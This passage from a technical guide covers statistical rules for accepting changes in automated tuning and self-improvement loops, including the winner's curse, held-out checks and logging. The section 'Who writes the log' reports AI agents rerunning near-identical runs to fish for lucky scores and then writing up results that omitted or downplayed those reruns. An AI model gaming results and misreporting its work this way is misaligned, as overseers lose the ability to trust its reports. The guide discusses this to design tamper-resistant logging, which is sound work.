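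This is encouraging, but PACE accepted only five changes with each model, too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. In separate runs with no planted improvement, it made a few false acceptances, about one in three runs with each of the two smallest models. In the main experiment, a paired test of fixed size also kept the one real improvement in each run and no other changes. The results therefore support using some statistical test more strongly than they support choosing PACE in particular.

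In another experiment, the planted instruction was milder, and removing it raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18 points, though 17% of the edits it kept were false acceptances. PACE gained 14 points with no false acceptances. ZayxShawn says PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than keeping a useless change.

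The 5% guarantee covers each decision separately, so false acceptances can still add up over a run. The experiments used one family of models with at most 3 billion parameters, and none involved code. For run times, counting only wins and losses also wastes information. In the 100-second example, a change that saves 2 seconds would win about 85% of pairs, and PACE would need about 13 pairs on average to accept it. The probability ratio test needs about six because it also uses the size of each difference.

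### Requiring several inputs to agree

A harness that tests on several inputs can require improvement on more than one of them. *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that builds a library of instructions and tools while it solves scientific problems. Each field has two validation tasks, and the agent attempts each once. With so few attempts, one lucky success could be enough to justify an update. ScienceClaw therefore accepts an update only if the overall score rises, at least two task scores improve and at most one gets worse.

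The paper calculates the effect with a simple model of the two tasks. If an update with no effect has a 10% chance of seeming to improve each task and a 10% chance of seeming to harm it, a rule that accepts any overall gain will accept the update 17% of the time. The guard accepts it only 1% of the time, because both tasks have to seem to improve by chance.

The guard rejects real gains for the same reason. An update that improves each task with a 50% chance and harms it with a 10% chance passes 65% of the time without the guard and 25% of the time with it. Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how many of the agent's updates are useful. If one update in five is like this and the rest have no effect, about half of the accepted updates are useless without the guard, compared with 14% with it. But the guard also rejects more than 60% of the useful updates the agent would otherwise have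 kept.

These percentages come from the model, not from measurements. In the experiments, ScienceClaw accepted 70 of 161 updates, so the guard didn't stop progress. With only one validation task, it would, because two tasks could never improve.

One rule for code might keep a change only if it is faster on at least three of five test files and slower on at most one. This rule is easy to explain and does not require an estimate of the noise. However, it would reject a change that greatly speeds up one kind of input and does not affect the others, even though good optimizations often work this way.

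### Testing the limit instead of the speed

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since the loss varies from run to run, someone could train many times and submit the one run that happened to reach the target. The rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy from February 2025, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

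Suppose ten runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0015. The standard error is 0.0015 ÷ √10 = 0.00047, so the average is 3.2 standard errors below the limit of 3.28. This exceeds the threshold of 2.8 for ten runs, so the record would count. If the average were 3.2790, it would be only 2.1 standard errors below the limit, and the contestant would need more runs or a slightly longer training schedule.

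The test applies only to the guard, model quality, and the February 2025 rules don't require a similar test of the time. This makes sense when a change saves minutes, as changes did in the early records. Recent gains are much smaller. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. The contestants had added a component that improved the model, then used the extra quality to train for 30 fewer steps. Noise in the time also matters when gains are this small, so a loop with the same goal should test both model quality and time.

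Another track of the contest avoids timing noise by counting training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that worked on this track for two weeks and made about 10,000 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The contest's noise rule affected the search. At one point, Claude marked a promising result in its log as blocked by the noise floor, after new seeds made it look like a "lottery". The agents confirmed some of their leading results with 8 runs and others with as many as 31.

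### Choosing a rule

Rules that make fewer errors generally need more runs. The table compares four rules on the 100-second program, using alternated pairs, with noise of 1.9 seconds per pair and a real gain of 2 seconds. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and its size is known.

| Rule | Pairs needed for the real gain | Keeps the real gain | Keeps a no-effect change |
|---|---|---|---|
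| Greedy acceptance | 1 | 85% | 50% |
| Fixed-size test | 6 | 80% | 5% |
| Fixed-size test | 10 | 95% | 5% |
| Probability ratio test | about 6 on average | 95% | 5% |
| PACE's bet | about 13 on average | nearly always, if the budget allows | at most 5% |

When a run takes seconds, there is little reason to skip a proper test. The probability ratio test needs the fewest runs if the noise is stable and well measured. A signed-rank test on a fixed number of pairs is safer if some runs have large interruptions, and it is easier to use correctly. PACE suits results that are either right or wrong, such as a language model's answers, especially when the improvements are large.

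For five-minute GPU runs, the right rule depends on the size of the gains. With the noise that Gao and colleagues measured, one run of each version is usually enough to detect a gain of 0.003 bits per byte. A gain of 0.001 takes about seven runs of each version, or 70 minutes in total. A loop can therefore start with single runs while the gains are large and switch to repeated runs once most gains are too small to distinguish from noise in a single run. It's best to set the switching point before the loop starts, so that the agent can't loosen the rule to keep a particular change.

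How strict the rule should be also depends on how much trouble a false acceptance would cause. A one-line change is easy to remove the next morning, but a complicated cache does more damage because every later change has to work around it. Prime Intellect's agents spent about 5% of their runs removing components one at a time to see which ones still helped. In the last round, this improved the record by about 20 steps because some components were doing harm. A team that plans such a cleanup can use a looser rule, perhaps a 10% risk of a false acceptance per change. If changes go straight into a product, it makes more sense to limit the risk to 1% and accept that the loop will miss some small gains.

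## Correcting for many attempts on the same evaluation

An acceptance rule with a 5% error rate still keeps about five of every 100 changes that do nothing. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also makes the score look better than it is, because the best measurement is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the value most.

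### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the 100-second program and none affects its speed. The harness times each version once, with noise of 3 seconds, and the loop uses greedy acceptance. The number of changes the loop keeps depends on how it scores the incumbent.

If the harness times the incumbent again for each comparison, the loop keeps about 50 changes, which appear to save an average of 3.4 seconds each. These apparent savings add up to about 170 seconds, which is longer than the program takes to run.

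If each candidate has to beat the stored best time instead, every lucky run makes the next acceptance harder. The first candidate beats the baseline half the time. The next one needs the best of three times, which happens one time in three, and the one after that needs the best of four. The expected number of kept changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The tuner accepts only about four useless changes, but the final time it logs is the best of 101 measurements of equally fast programs. On average, that time is 2.5 standard deviations below the true time, so the log shows about 92.5 seconds for a program that still takes 100.

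| Measurements | How much the best one flatters the code, in noise deviations | On the 100-second program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.1 s |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 s |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 s |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 s |

The error grows slowly with the number of attempts, and averaging four runs per version halves it.

Timing the winner again exposes this kind of luck, because the program goes back to its usual speed, but it won't catch a change that happens to suit the selection set. If a new parsing routine is fast on the five test files and slow on most others, it will win every time the harness runs those five files. Detecting the problem requires timing the routine on inputs the loop hasn't used.

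### A lucky score blocks later gains

Once the stored time is 92.5 seconds, a candidate that truly saves 2 seconds has to run 5.5 seconds faster than its average to be kept. This effect, called lock-in, lowers the candidate's chance of being kept to about 3%, compared with 68% against a fresh timing of the incumbent.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a loop where an AI agent rewrote the prompts and tools around a language model that plans trips. The paper calls these prompts and tools the harness, which here doesn't include the scoring code. In an early run, the score from one lucky evaluation became the one to beat, and the loop then rejected eight candidates in a row whose scores were within noise of it.

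In later runs, they measured each new incumbent four more times before judging the next candidate. Three versions that had won with scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 fell to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when remeasured. These drops are larger than the noise in a four-run average, about 0.012. Scores for the same setup could also drift by up to 0.05 between nights, which may explain part of the difference.

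Tian and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average overstatement from picking the best of *K* candidates:

overstatement ≤ σ × √(2 ln *K*)

where σ is the noise in each candidate's score. With their single-run noise of 0.023, choosing among 30 candidates could inflate the winner by up to 0.06 on average. Four runs per candidate reduce the limit to 0.03.

A lucky stored score makes greedy acceptance strict, which is why only four of the 100 useless changes got in. Measuring the incumbent again removes that strictness, so remeasuring works best with a rule that requires a clear margin, such as the tests for a single change.

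### Sixteen test questions or 256

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied both effects in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. Their figures don't carry over directly to performance tuning because they tuned instructions for accuracy rather than code for speed, but the loop selects changes in the same way.

The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by intent (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on the same selection set in every round, and greedy acceptance kept the best one if it beat the current one. Another 600 questions formed the held-out set.

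Their statistical model splits each measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The four candidates share an error because they all face the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent was unlucky on those questions, all four look better than they are. The own error differs between candidates and distorts the choice among them. On questions the loop hasn't used before, the shared error averages zero, and the measured gain of the best candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

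κ × *e*² ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, and *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains. The factor κ is the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

Suppose the candidates' true gains vary by 3 percentage points, and each candidate's own measurement error is 6 points with 16 questions. The best of four candidates will look 6.9 points better than the average of the four, but only 1.4 points of that are real. With 256 questions, the error falls to 1.5 points, and the best candidate will look 3.5 points better than the average, of which 2.8 are real.

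The bias is worse when most proposals do harm, because harmful proposals pass only by luck. If a change lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise, greedy acceptance keeps it 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain is 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out set, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

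For changes that ordinary loops accepted in the first round using 16 questions, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. The model fit individual tasks less well. On Banking77 it predicted 7.0 points, but the observed figure was 12.9, based on only four accepted changes. When a candidate had to beat an incumbent chosen on the same questions, the overstatement was 5.2 points instead of the predicted 9.7. This is consistent with lock-in, since the incumbent's score already included some luck, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

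For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Task and model size (billions of parameters) | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | The same, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
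| TREC, 7 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In a single run, some of this excess can arise because the 16 questions drawn were easier than average from the start. The overstatement of the gain excludes this effect, because the gain is the final score minus the starting version's score on the same questions.

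A newer model that started from a good instruction had the same problem. With 16 questions, its loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77.

Scoring each candidate on 256 questions instead of 16 takes 16 times as many evaluations, and a loop may do just as well by using those evaluations to try more candidates. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, with a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations. Its real gain on TREC was about 19 points whether it selected prompts on 16, 64 or 256 questions, so the smallest set was good enough for finding a better prompt. But GEPA's own scores on the 16 questions implied a gain of 38.8 points, about twice the real one.

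### Stricter rules didn't improve whole runs

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A significance test looked at the questions that only one version got right, and required a result at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm chose the best candidate on half of the questions and kept it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.
- A calibrated gate used an earlier run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and kept a candidate only if its expected true gain was positive.

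If measurement errors are independent, the gate requires a measured gain of at least

average harm × noise variance ÷ variance of true gains

In the earlier TREC runs with the smaller model, proposals after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the noise with 16 questions is 8 points, a candidate has to score about 12 points higher before it is more likely than not to be a real improvement. With 256 questions, the noise is 2 points and a measured gain of 0.7 points is enough.

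None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the calibrated gate ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though either difference could be due to chance. The significance test ended 7.4 points lower on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one. It kept only three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance kept 69 changes, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy, but it also kept real improvements that 16 questions were too few to confirm.

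The stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. Greedy acceptance with 16 questions lost 0.47 points per decision, and the calibrated gate did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted 8% of the time instead of 44%. In a whole run, lock-in may already provide some of that strictness. In a small trial with 64 questions, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of accepted changes, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This supports the idea only tentatively, because each version had just three runs.

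### Why PACE looked better

ZayxShawn reported much better results for PACE, the betting rule that keeps a prompt edit only after a convincing run of wins. Differences between the designs explain most of the disagreement.

ZayxShawn planted an improvement worth 57 to 74 points of accuracy. Any reasonable test can detect a gain that size, and there were almost no other gains for a strict rule to miss. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC gained accuracy in several smaller steps, so a strict rule missed more. A set of 16 questions also rarely produces the eight or more wins that PACE needs.

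The two studies also handled the incumbent's score differently. Hu and Tang stored each answer, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, the model's answers varied randomly and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false acceptances. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. This result resembles the case in which the loop times the incumbent again and keeps 50 of 100 useless changes. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in early runs on Banking77, but it didn't recur in their main study.

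Finally, ZayxShawn emphasizes how many useless edits are accepted, while Hu and Tang emphasize how good the final version is. The studies' results on final quality are closer than they seem. With the planted improvement, greedy acceptance and PACE both raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 57 points. Hu and Tang didn't run PACE's exact rule over whole runs. In their early trials on TREC, a similar betting rule accepted nothing with 16 questions, but with 64 it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

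A strict rule is more practical for code speed, because a build that takes seconds can run enough times to confirm most real gains.

### Raising the bar for every attempt

The Bonferroni correction, the standard correction for many tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If a tuner makes 100 attempts, it must test each one at a significance level of 0.05% to keep the risk of any false acceptance below 5%. Detecting a 2-second gain on the 100-second program then takes 16 alternated pairs of runs instead of six.

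ZayxShawn objects that an open-ended loop doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run. A schedule can handle this by giving each new attempt a smaller share of the 5%, but later candidates then need increasingly strong evidence to be accepted. ZayxShawn tried a related method that instead limits the share of acceptances that are false. At its strictest setting, the method missed even the planted improvement.

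Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, used simulated trading strategies to measure when such strictness helps. Each run had 40 strategies, five of which Zheng had given a real advantage. Plain search adopted the strategy with the best past results. A gate required four checks before adoption, including one that adjusts for the number of strategies tried. A third method, the control, adopted plain search's choice at random times, about as often as the gate adopted a strategy. If the gate differed from plain search only in adopting less often, the control would have done equally well.

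| Real advantage, in standard errors | False adoptions by plain search | Runs in which the gate adopted anything | False adoptions by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.4 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.9 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With weak signals, the gate made fewer errors than the control but rejected nearly everything. The 40% in the top row is based on only about seven adoptions in 400 runs. With strong signals, plain search rarely made errors, so the gate had almost none to correct. This is another reason for a tuning loop to tighten its rule as the gains shrink.

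Zheng's gate initially rejected every strategy, even those with an advantage of four standard errors, because it used absolute returns, and swings in the whole market hid the differences between strategies. Once it compared each strategy with the market average, it adopted one with a real advantage of that size in 98% of runs. Timing two versions of a program at different moments on a busy machine causes the same problem. In both cases, the agent appears to have had no good ideas. A team can check for this by planting a known gain, for example by adding a 2-second pause to the baseline and counting how often the rule keeps a candidate that removes it.

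### Telling the agent less

Because every score reveals something about the selection set, two methods from 2015 limit how much the agent learns from it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard for machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on hidden test data. The leaderboard shows a team's best score so far. That score changes only when a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step, and the leaderboard then rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 0.05, entries with error rates of 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.23 would appear as 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. After the first entry, the team could see at most six improvements, however many more entries it submitted.

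The price is that small gains stay invisible. According to notes titled *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions*, the theory calls for a step proportional to

(ln(*k* × *n*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3)

for *k* entries and *n* test items. Ignoring the constant factor, 100 entries on 10,000 items need a step of about 0.11, which would hide most of the gains a tuning loop finds. The method also worked well on real entries from a contest on the Kaggle platform, so a smaller step may be enough in practice. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the worst-case error by adding randomness.

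Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout*, let an analyst check many results against the same held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) sets out the algorithm, called Thresholdout. In a tuning loop, it would work like this:

1. The agent measures a candidate on the selection set and finds a 12% gain.
2. The algorithm measures the candidate on the held-out set and keeps the result secret.
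3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, say 3 points, the algorithm returns the 12% the agent already knew.
4. If the held-out gain is only 5%, the algorithm returns about 5%, with a little random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

An agent that isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the held-out data, so the data stays useful for many checks. The random error, which is also added to the threshold, makes it hard to reconstruct the held-out data from the answers. Both methods assume that a score averages over many independent items, so they suit a benchmark with thousands of questions or requests much better than one with five test files.

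### A run with nothing to find

A team can also directly measure how much its loop overstates gains by giving the loop 100 candidates that change only comments and letting it select as usual. Any gain it reports is false. This extends the A/A test from one comparison to the whole loop.

One such run isn't enough, as Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own answers. They evaluated an untrained model twice, asking for one answer to each of 200 math problems. Between the two runs, it seemed to have learned six problems and lost nine. Much of this came from the server processing requests in batches, which can change a model's output slightly. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

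Xu and colleagues also counted problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts and then solved at least once in another 128. The untrained model "newly solved" 7 of 25. Each success was a single lucky answer, so they began requiring two correct answers. They had fitted this rule to one sample of noise, and across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of unsolved problems still passed. They replaced the rule with a statistical test against 11 pooled evaluations of the untrained model. Someone tuning code can easily make the same mistake by choosing a noise threshold just high enough to reject the false gains from one no-change run.

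### Scoring the start and the finish on unused data

The simplest remedy leaves the loop alone and corrects its report. After the search ends, the harness scores the starting version and the final version on data the loop never used for selection. Hu and Tang measured how far each kind of estimate typically was from the true gain (the root-mean-square error, in points):

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
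|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's scores, corrected by formula | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 64 unused questions | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused questions | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, the loop overestimated the gain by 10.8 points on average. Scoring both versions on 64 unused questions removed that bias and took about a tenth of the resources used by the search. A single estimate from this check was still typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average true gain of 6.2. Confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. The check is also less useful when it is much smaller than the selection set. With 256 selection questions, the loop's scores were more accurate than a check on 64 new ones.

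The formula in the table shrinks each accepted gain according to the estimated noise and needs no extra data. It removed most of the average bias, but its estimates in individual settings ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because it can't detect luck that all the candidates share.

When tuning code for speed, the final check needs new timings as well as new inputs. Detecting a 1-second gain on the 100-second program takes about 23 alternated pairs of runs, or 77 minutes. Testing each of 100 candidates this way would take more than five days.

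The held-out set stays reliable only if nobody uses it to choose between versions. If a team scores ten saved versions on it and ships the best, that version's score is inflated again, by about 1.5 standard errors if all ten are equally good.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method for a team that still has several finalists when its search ends. The team freezes the list of finalists and takes a pool of new test items. It splits the pool at random, uses one half to weight the finalists by their scores and the other half to measure them, then averages the results over ten splits. In tests on math and law questions, the best finalist's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's results stayed within 0.2 points of it.

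That comparison favors SIREN, because the reference uses the same weighting. With the paper's settings, a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the average of all the finalists. Some of the 1 to 3 points is therefore the real difference between the best finalist and an average one. A team that will ship a single version could instead choose the winner on one half and score it on the other, an approach Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested.

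### One signal to steer, another to certify

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this separation into automated research from the start. The design is based on fuzz testing, which looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most inputs don't cause a crash, so the fuzzer decides what to try next using code coverage, the parts of the program an input reaches. A separate check determines whether a bug exists. Similarly, the research agent can freely optimize the signal that guides its search, but the test that certifies a result returns only a general verdict, never a score the agent could try to raise.

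He and colleagues warn about relying on one score, citing an analysis of MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions for AI agents. The agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Submitting the one with the best test score would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap probably overstates the loss, since choosing by test score also favors lucky results. He and colleagues predict that a protected final test will reduce false discoveries, and they propose experiments to check.

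Separating the steering signal from the certifying test fits Hu and Tang's results, in which greedy acceptance on a small set often found good instructions but gave poor estimates of their gains. For a tuning loop, the steering signal could be an instruction count or a short benchmark. Requiring a modest margin of improvement before accepting a change would keep useless code from piling up. The certifying test would time the real workload on unused inputs. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about those inputs, so if the final version fails and the agent resumes work, the next check needs new inputs.

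## Recording every attempt

Correcting a result for the number of attempts requires knowing how many there were, which the final code doesn't show. With a log of every attempt, a developer can count them, rerun an old version that gave a surprising result, and check the agent's summary of its work against what it actually ran. The agent can also use the log to avoid repeating ideas that have already failed.

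### What an entry should contain

Three attempts on the 20-second build might look like this in a full log (the values are invented):

| Field | Kept | Discarded | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | 7c1e | b40a | e92d |
| Parent version | 3fa8 (baseline) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Hypothesis | Type-checking outside libraries is wasted work | Lighter compression saves time | Another bundling tool writes files faster |
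| Parent's times (s) | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2, 19.8 | 17.6, 17.5, 17.8, 17.6, 17.5 | none |
| Candidate's times (s) | 17.5, 17.7, 17.6, 17.4, 17.8 | 17.5, 17.6, 17.6, 17.3, 17.5 | none |
| Guards | tests pass, 610 of 800 MB | tests pass, 600 of 800 MB | not reached |
| Machine | build-02, 8 cores, 3.0 GHz | build-02, 8 cores, 3.0 GHz | build-02, 8 cores, 3.0 GHz |
| Seed | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| Cost | 5 min, $0.40 | 5 min, $0.30 | 9 s, $0.55 |
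| Decision | keep | discard | crash |
| Reason | faster in all 5 pairs, by 2.4 s on average | only 0.1 s faster on average, could easily be noise | the new tool can't read the project's style files |

The parent version is the code the agent modified in a given attempt. Without a record of it, parallel compilation would look like a gain over the original build, even though it slowed down the version the agent added it to. If a kept change later turns out to be useless, the parent field also identifies every version built on it.

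Takagi, in *Building Infrastructure for Autonomous Research*, tried to measure how doubt accumulates along a chain of kept versions. A small loop ran 21 experiments on an image classifier, of which 3 were kept (including the baseline), 16 were discarded and 2 crashed. Takagi gave each result a confidence score based on reproducibility, statistical evidence, effect size and code quality. Compounded along the three kept versions, confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.27. The scores are shaky, since they didn't reliably separate kept runs from discarded ones, and a large drop in accuracy could count as strong evidence. But confidence should still fall along the chain, because a version that depends on three doubtful results is more doubtful than any one of them.

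Storing the raw times, rather than a single average, lets a team apply a different test later without rerunning anything. By a paired t-test, a change with no effect would do as well as the discarded change about 12% of the time, so a team that later decides to accept a 15% risk can go back and find candidates like it.

The seed here sets which version runs first in each pair, and in a training script it also sets the model's starting weights. Machine details matter most when several people pool their logs. *Autoresearch Benchmark*, which compares language models as tuning agents, collects 14 columns from contributors, including the GPU's name, the baseline version and energy use. It ranks models by the share of experiments that improve the result, which cannot be calculated unless failures are recorded too. That share is a poor measure of skill, however, because greedy acceptance keeps more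 useless changes when measurements are noisier.

The record should also state why each crashed run failed. One of Takagi's crashes came from a faulty code change, and the other happened because the loop couldn't parse the language model's reply. Only the first is evidence against the idea being tested. A crashed run's score should be left blank, but autoresearch instructs its agent to enter zero. Lower scores are better there, so a script that looks for the best run without excluding crashes would pick a crashed one.

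### What autoresearch writes down

The results table in Karpathy's autoresearch has five columns: the commit, the validation loss, peak memory, the status and a short description. The Apple adaptation adds a column for training speed. The status can be "keep", "discard" or "crash", and the instructions give a sample row for each.

The table records discarded experiments as well as kept ones. Bob (2026), in *Karpathy's autoresearch has no memory. Here's what we added*, wrongly says that it records only kept ones. The status column would be pointless if every experiment in the table had been kept. The public report of the March overnight run also lists dead ends, and Tan could not have reported 29 kept changes out of 276 from a table of only successes.

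Bob has a better case on two related points. The branch contains only kept versions, because the agent resets the code after each failure. The instructions also require the agent to write to the table after every run, but no step in the loop includes reading the table before choosing the next idea. Bob's loop for gptme, a coding agent, had the same gap, and once the easy gains were gone, the agent kept trying similar changes that didn't work.

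### When only a summary line remains

Autoresearch commits each candidate before running it. If the candidate is rejected, a reset leaves its commit outside any branch. Git normally keeps that commit on the same machine for about a month and may then delete it, and ordinary copies of the project never include it. The table still lists the commit's identifier, but it can't be used to retrieve the code once the commit is deleted. *Telemetry & Results*, the documentation of a similar tool, describes a log that omits the identifier for discarded runs.

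A description like "raise the learning rate to 0.05" is enough to recreate the code, but "add a cache to the parser, no gain" is much less useful. The cache may have been a bad idea, or a bug may have kept the program from ever using it, and a reader needs the code to tell which.

Saving the code from every attempt also lets a team rescore its attempts after fixing a fault in the harness. Budanaz and colleagues did this after replacing their flawed input generator. If they had saved only a summary of each answer, they would have had to start over.

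Some rejected changes are real improvements that measured poorly by chance. In the earlier example of quick screening, about three of the ten good ideas are logged as failures. Only about one in 30 of all rejected changes is a real gain, but the share rises to about one in four among the six or seven that passed the quick comparison and failed the full test. These near misses are the best place to look for missed gains or ideas to combine, and both uses require the code for the rejected changes.

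The harness can easily record every attempt by giving it a permanent git tag, which usually takes up a few kilobytes, and saving the full output of the run alongside the tag.

### Who writes the log

In autoresearch, the agent fills in the results table itself. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI suggests why this is risky. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong baseline, with no internet access.

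By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar clock times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

The agents' write-ups implied success, but both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

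GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It is a newer model and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name.

Inventing a technique is much harder than speeding up a build, so the 15% is weak evidence of how well agents tune code. The reporting problem applies more directly to tuning, because any agent that writes its own log can leave out a rerun or give a misleading description. The researchers found the reruns only by reviewing the agents' work. In a log written by the harness, the reruns would have appeared as rows with almost the same code and different seeds.

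The harness can record every field in the sample log except the hypothesis, which it can't observe. The agent supplies the hypothesis before the run, so it can't adjust the prediction to fit the result. Any explanation the agent adds afterward should go in a separate field marked as the agent's.

In an append-only log, the harness can add rows but nobody can change or delete old ones. Corrections go in new rows that refer to the old ones. Autoresearch's table isn't append-only, because git doesn't track it and so can't show later edits. A simple arrangement is to store the log with the harness, under the same separate account. The harness can also include in each row a checksum of the previous row, so that an edit or deletion breaks the chain of checksums. Copying the latest checksum to another machine helps, because someone with full access could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

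The harness should add a row to the log when a run starts and another when it ends. Otherwise an agent could stop a run that was going badly, and the attempt would go unrecorded. The log still misses any benchmark the agent runs outside the harness, in its own workspace. To count every attempt on the selection set, the harness has to be the only way to reach that data.

### How the number of trials changes the verdict

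Finance has had the same problem for decades. An analyst can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices and present only the best. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of a strategy, is its average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adjusts this ratio for the number of strategies the analyst tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

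The method first estimates the best ratio that luck alone would produce among *N* strategies with no skill:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials, γ is about 0.577 and *e* about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With a single trial, SR₀ is simply zero. The second step compares the observed ratio SR with this threshold:

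deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

*T* is the number of returns, and SR is the ratio per period, not per year. Skewness describes how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis describes how often extreme ones occur. The result is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio is SR₀ would have produced a lower ratio than the one observed.

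Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the trials differ only as much as they would by chance.

| Strategies tried | Best annual ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.9% |
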